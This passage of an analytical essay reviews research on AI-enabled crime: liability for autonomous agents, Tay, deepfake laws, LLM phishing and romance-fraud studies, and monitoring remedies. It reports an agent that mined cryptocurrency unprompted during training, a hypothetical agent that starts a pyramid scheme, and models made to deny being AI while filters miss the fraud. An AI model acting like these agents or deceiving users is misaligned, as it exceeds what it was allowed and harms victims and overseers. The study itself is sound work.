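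If a user asked for the attack, that user is in Saunders's position. But Krook imagines a user who types "make me lots of money" and later discovers that the agent has hired people and set up a pyramid scheme. In that case, the user and the workers are all innocent, and the agent is not a legal person.

Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios: the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker. Of the twenty cases, Krook finds one party clearly liable, ten possibly liable and nine not liable. This count overstates the gap in liability. Five of the nine are the agent, counted once per scenario. Another is an anonymous user, whom a court could convict if the police found them and proved their intention. The remaining three are the user and the developer of an agent that turns to crime unprompted, and the developer of one agent in a large network.

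In another respect, Krook understates the gap. Citing a 1985 decision, Krook says that a user whose agent commits a larger crime than requested is liable for it if it is of the same kind and the user foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intention.

Krook gives no example of an agent that has hired people for a crime. The closest real case is an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to.

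### Punishment without fault

Strict liability would close much of the gap by removing the need to prove a guilty mind. Krook proposes it for users and hired workers when the risk is common knowledge, and for developers whose agents cause large-scale harm. One of Krook's models is the Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable without fault. Someone whose trading program had already spoofed would be like the keeper of a dog known to bite.

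Floridi's "faultless responsibility" extends responsibility to everyone who contributed to the outcome, including programmers, vendors and users, even if each person's action was harmless by itself. This suits AI systems, which often involve so many people that no single one is clearly to blame.

Williams objects that only a guilty mind entitles the criminal law to condemn someone, and that difficulty in proving it is no reason to drop the requirement. King and colleagues add that a light sentence may be inadequate for a grave crime yet still too heavy for someone who was not at fault. McAllister similarly objects to treating torture by a robot as a product defect, since the manufacturer's insurer might simply pay the fine.

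These objections are strong against prison sentences but weaker against fines and compensation. Floridi's account gives a good reason to make a group of companies pay for harm they jointly caused, but a much weaker reason to imprison one of their programmers.

Strict liability may not cover wholly unforeseeable harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, point out that even strict liability in civil law usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm. They propose a guarantee scheme, funded at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate victims whose claims would probably fail in court. It would resemble the schemes that protect customers when a financial firm collapses, and courts would not have to assign fault where there was none just so that victims could be compensated. But if careful and careless firms paid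 the same contribution, the scheme would do little to prevent harm.

Krook recommends an Australian doctrine, "systems intentionality", that deals better with deliberate ignorance. It allows a court to infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. If a trading firm designed its reports so that no manager would learn how the program made money, that design could be evidence against the firm. Prosecutors would still have to prove fault, but they would not need to find one employee who knew everything.

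### Harassment, synthetic images and torture

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and users soon taught it to write abuse, some of it aimed at a feminist activist. The company withdrew Tay within 48 hours. Critics blamed Microsoft for releasing a learning program on a platform with well-known harassment problems, while others blamed the users. King and colleagues regard the case as difficult because people disagree about whose intention the tweets expressed.

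English law makes prosecuting harassment somewhat easier. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers a course of conduct that a person knows "or ought to know" amounts to harassment, so a prosecutor need not prove intention. The prosecutor would still have to show that the bot's tweets were Microsoft's own conduct. The case against a user who deliberately used the bot to harass someone would be simpler, because that is perpetration by another.

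Synthetic sexual images seldom raise this problem, since a person usually chooses the victim and requests the image. But the law lacked a suitable offence. In England and Wales, it has been a crime since January 2024 to share an intimate image that shows or appears to show someone who has not consented. A 2025 act also made it a crime to create or request such an image of an adult, effective February 2026. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic computer-generated ones.

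It is harder to say whether the maker of the tool is also a criminal. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to the law firm RPC's briefing *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the existing regulation of online services. In January 2026, French prosecutors extended an existing investigation of the social network X to sexual deepfakes that users had made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

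The evidence on torture is very thin. King and colleagues found one paper on AI in interrogation, which McAllister wrote as a law student. It describes two machines, neither of which tortured anyone. One was a simple program that questioned an alleged agent in a 1983 CIA experiment. The other was a border kiosk whose developers said it detected lies with up to 90% accuracy in the laboratory.

McAllister's legal argument is stronger than the technical evidence. The UN Convention Against Torture covers only pain that someone inflicts intentionally. In the early 2000s, American government lawyers argued that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain, but did so to obtain information, lacked the necessary intent. An official who left the questioning to a machine could use the same excuse more easily. McAllister therefore proposes an additional protocol to the convention that would define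 torture by conduct and hold people liable for what their machines do.

Existing law covers part of this problem. McAllister reports that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who gives an order while aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will result has accepted that crime. The same reasoning could apply to an official who deployed an interrogation machine knowing that it was likely to torture, but it would not apply to one who did not know this.

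### Statutes on acts by AI

Some legislatures have addressed the excuse that the AI did it. Under a 2024 Utah law, a person can be guilty of an offence if they intentionally prompt generative AI to commit it or otherwise intentionally cause it to do so. The law puts perpetration by another into statute and has the same limit, which is that the person must have acted intentionally.

Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The rule does not apply to criminal trials.

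Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way a self-driving car drives itself, and makes a company answerable to the regulator. On Hallevy's reasoning, as Kingston explains, the law might instead hold the car's program guilty of speeding, because speeding is a strict liability offence. Under the act, the company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it has to provide, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies as a result. This lets prosecutors examine decisions that people made, such as what to tell the regulator about a known fault. If trading firms had a similar duty to examine their programs' orders and report what they found, they would have much less to gain from leaving those orders unexamined.

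## Fraud, drugs and influence over people: why AI-assisted crime is hard to detect

In identity fraud, a criminal usually gathers personal data about someone first and then uses it to impersonate that person, often to a bank. King and colleagues describe three ways AI could help with the first phase. Social bots can send friend requests and then read what people share only with their friends. Chatbots can coax information out of people. Software can also write phishing messages, which trick people into clicking a link or entering a password. In the second phase, a synthetic voice might fool a bank's staff or its voice-recognition system. The Adobe program that King and colleagues cite needed a 20-minute recording to copy someone's voice.

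Many social media users accept friend requests from fake accounts. In experiments cited in the paper, 30–40% of users accepted a request from a bot, and 60% did if they had a friend in common with it. In 2009 Bilge and colleagues sent requests from cloned profiles, which copy a real person's details, and LinkedIn users accepted 56% of them. Copying a profile from a different network worked better than copying one from the same network, where users might notice that their friend had two accounts. These experiments took place long before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, so software needs little intelligence to carry out this part of the fraud, getting a request accepted.

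### Phishing by volume

The paper's evidence on phishing comes from Seymour and Tully, two data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX. Their *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering* (2016) presented a program that picked out Twitter users, wrote each a short message about a topic they often discussed, and added a link that recorded clicks. In a pilot, they sent messages to 90 people who had used the hashtag "#cat". After two days, 27 clicks, or 30%, had definitely come through Twitter. Including clicks of unknown origin, some of which bots may have caused, could put the rate as high as 66%. In the white paper that accompanied their slides, Seymour and Tully compare their results with rates of 5–14% for mass phishing and 45% for messages written by hand, but those figures come from other people's studies in other settings.

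They also held a two-hour contest between the program and a person.

| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | about 200 | 819 |
| Clicks | 49 | 275 |
| Click rate | about 25% | 34% |

The program got 5.6 times as many clicks as the person because it reached 4.1 times as many people and had 1.4 times the click rate. At the person's click rate it would still have got about 200 clicks, so reaching more people alone accounts for two thirds of its lead. The higher click rate doesn't show that the program wrote good messages, because the person was pasting the same messages under different hashtags.

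Language models have since made phishing messages much better. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an early study led by Fred Heiding, 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, and 69–79% clicked on emails people wrote using a set of persuasion rules. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found no such gap in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), an experiment with 101 volunteers randomly assigned to four groups. Fully automated emails and emails by human experts each had a click rate of 54%, compared with 56% for automated emails with some human help and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

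This tie is less informative than it looks. In the preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the experts wrote one email for all 25 people in their group, while the program researched each person online and wrote to them individually. With groups that small, the result is consistent with a true click rate anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The volunteers had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had reason to expect unfamiliar messages with links.

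In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test on about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. They used small, freely available models on their own hardware, as a cautious criminal might.

| Study | Generic emails | Best fully automated emails | Best emails by people |
|---|---|---|---|
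| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

In the university test, as in 2016, the software's main advantage to a criminal was volume. People who wrote to each recipient individually were more than twice as persuasive as the software, but they needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. The software took about 45 seconds per email, so it could write about 960 in 12 hours. At a click rate of 10%, those would get 96 clicks, four times as many, for less than $30.

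People with the most public information were the least likely to click, apparently because the models paraphrased detailed profiles and drifted off the subject. Czybik and colleagues expect stronger models to do better.

### What the official figures count

It is less clear from crime figures how much of this happens outside experiments. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it gives separate figures for AI, with 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3%). KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists voice clones, fake profiles and forged identity documents among the methods.

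The AI figures cover complaints that mention AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. They therefore leave out victims who never noticed that a voice was synthetic, and may include some who wrongly suspected it was. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right if undetected cases outnumber mistaken suspicions. They probably do, because victims fooled by a good fake have no reason to mention AI.

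Phishing complaints are just as hard to interpret. They fell by about a third, from around 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while language models were getting better at writing phishing emails. Perhaps there was less phishing, or perhaps fewer people recognised it.

European police are more confident about the trend. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and warns that generative AI makes it more personal and convincing. Reported fraud in Europe rose by almost 70% in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*, and Interpol expects AI to push it higher. But that figure covers all fraud, so it doesn't measure how much of the increase AI caused.

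### Can a bot deceive someone for weeks?

King and colleagues doubted that bots could manipulate an individual over a long period, because conversational AI was too limited. No social media bot could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a text conversation whether the other party is human. They expected criminals to use a "cyborg" instead, meaning a person assisted by a bot or a bot assisted by a person.

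Large language models can now pass the Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported this result, and *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated it in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In the 36 games there, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

In romance-baiting fraud, the fraudster befriends or courts someone for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment site. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested the friendship stage. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed to be human. One was a human and the other a language model with added typing delays, small spelling mistakes and a memory of earlier days. Participants trusted the model more and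 sent it at least 70% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the model and 18% for the human.

The human partners were university staff who did this as part of their jobs, with six hours of training and far less practice than professional fraudsters. The two partners also recommended different apps, and nobody asked for money. Even so, the doubt about what bots can do no longer holds, at least for a week of friendly conversation.

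"Artificial Intelligence Crime" has held up better as a description of what criminals do. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in fraud operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish or draft replies. This combination of human and machine matches what the paper calls a cyborg. None described a fully automated operation, and the gangs reserved the final request for money for their most skilled staff. Insiders said the change was slow because trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models.

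### Drugs without a crew

Smugglers, by contrast, want machines because the police can't arrest or question a machine. Between 2000 and 2016, prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, won more than 500 cases against smugglers who used crewed submarines, and the average sentence was ten years. King and colleagues fear that if police seized an uncrewed submarine, they would have no one to prosecute, especially if the evidence on board could self-destruct.

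However, the submarines they say American police had already seized were remote-controlled. Investigators can look for a remote-controlled vessel's operator and communications link. Such a vessel also needs no AI, so it does not meet the paper's own test for AI crime. An autonomous vessel could travel without a link and would be much harder to trace, but the seizures are not evidence that smugglers had one. Someone would still have to load it and meet it, so the police would have a chance to catch smugglers at either end.

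On street-level sales, the paper repeats a worry from 2005 that bots might befriend millions of teenagers and offer them drugs. Dealers have had an easier way to find customers through dark web markets, where buyers come looking for drugs and sellers have little need to befriend them first. Archetyp Market, which police closed in June 2025, had more than 600,000 users and over 17,000 listings, according to Europol.

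### Why monitoring fails

The uncrewed submarine is an example of the attribution problem, but much of the difficulty police now describe in tracing offenders has little to do with AI. Europol reports that criminals rent servers through chains of intermediaries and route their traffic through the internet connections of ordinary homes. By the time investigators ask for records, the data is often gone.

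Scale and speed make monitoring expensive. Running a bot costs far less than paying an expert to identify it. A platform can train software to find bots, but the software learns from bots that have already been caught, so it may score well on those and still miss better disguised ones. Bots can also imitate human habits, such as the times of day when people post. Trading programs are also difficult to monitor because they act quickly and change their strategies.

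Other crimes cross from one platform to another. A cloned profile may look normal on a network where the victim has no account. A stock exchange that doesn't monitor social media could miss the false posts behind a pump-and-dump scheme.

### Four remedies, and one cloned profile

King and colleagues found four proposed remedies. One is to build predictors from knowledge of a particular crime, since criminals can learn to avoid the general patterns that machine learning picks up. A predictor for company fraud might use signs such as whether the firm has an audit committee or whether its managers have weak moral values. King and colleagues note that the researchers who proposed these signs did not say which of them predict fraud. To detect cloned profiles, a site could ask users whether a new friend's location is what they would expect.

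Simulation could also reveal patterns of crime that investigators could look for. But a pattern is useful only if investigators can connect the accounts involved, and in financial markets, linking many orders to one owner takes great effort.

A third idea is to leave traces in the tools, as Adobe did by putting a watermark in its synthetic voices. Manufacturers could mark submarine parts in the same way. This works only if the tools' makers cooperate. Czybik and colleagues ran their models on their own hardware, where no company could have logged the requests or been sure that a watermark stayed in place. OpenAI can more easily detect the fraud gangs' use of ChatGPT because the traffic passes through its systems, although most of the workers hid their location.

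The most ambitious remedy is Ben van Lier's proposal that platforms monitor one another. Suppose a thief copies a woman's Facebook profile and opens a Twitter account in her name. The exchange would have four steps:

1. Twitter selects the details of the new account that could matter to Facebook, such as the name and photograph.
2. Twitter sends these details to Facebook.
3. Facebook finds the matching profile and asks the woman whether she opened the Twitter account.
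4. She says no, and Facebook informs Twitter, which can remove the account and learn from the case.

This would be quicker than waiting for someone to complain, which was Twitter's policy when King and colleagues wrote. But Twitter would have to give a competitor details of many honest users, and people with common names might receive constant enquiries. The exchange also can't protect anyone who has no Facebook account.

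Encryption is also a problem because romance fraudsters move promising targets to encrypted apps early on, and a platform that can't read the messages has nothing to select in the first step. Europol wants police to have more access to the data that online services hold. That might identify more offenders, but it would raise a much larger privacy question than exchanging profile details.

### Should defenders rely on AI?

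King and colleagues give a concrete reason to trust AI defences less than Brundage and colleagues did. Executives who commit fraud can obtain auditors' fraud-detection software, study what it looks for and change their methods. Malware authors can automate the same process by training one neural network to deceive another that detects malware.

Recent results are mixed for defenders. Heiding and colleagues asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge 381 emails. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. But there were only 18 legitimate emails, so the false alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which would be intolerable in a mail filter. Heiding and colleagues think language models strengthen attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders. In the university experiment, the commercial filters flagged one email out of 3,949.

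Czybik and colleagues emphasise most the measures that still work after someone has clicked a link in a phishing email. A second login check makes a stolen password less useful, and limits on what each account can reach keep one mistake from exposing the whole organisation. Neither measure depends on recognising whether a person or an AI wrote the email. This supports King and colleagues' request for alternatives to AI, though AI filters may still be useful as a first line of defence.

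### Influence over offenders and victims

Some researchers worry that chatbots and sex robots could normalise sexual violence, and some of them also fear that these machines might increase the desire for it. Antonella De Angeli pointed out that verbal abuse and sexual talk were common in anonymous conversations with chatbots. One argument is that a robot that simulated refusal would be worse than extreme pornography because the user would act out the offence.

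The argument depends on pornography having such an effect. King and colleagues cite a 2009 review by Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley, which concluded that researchers should discard the hypothesis that pornography contributes to sexual assault. This removes one reason for the fear, but it doesn't show that the robots are harmless, since watching something may affect people differently from acting it out. The philosopher John Danaher concluded that sex robots might increase sexual offences, reduce them or make no difference. Others think the robots could be used in therapy.

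King and colleagues recognise that the two proposed remedies are incompatible. One is to ban robots that simulate sexual offences, or to stop designers from giving chatbots a gender or ethnicity. Danaher discusses a ban on the robots as part of a set of laws to improve sexual morality, a rationale that doesn't require proof that they cause assaults. The other remedy is to keep humanlike agents and program them to object to abuse.

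They found no proposed remedy for the other psychological threat, the manipulation of users. The threat dates back to the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum found that people told his simple chatbot, ELIZA, surprisingly personal things. Today's safeguards do little against it. Gressel and colleagues found that a single instruction made commercial models deny being AI, and that three widely used content filters caught none of the romance-baiting conversations because each message was friendly and harmless by itself.

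Police can still act on the fraud itself. The FBI says Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to those scams in 2025.
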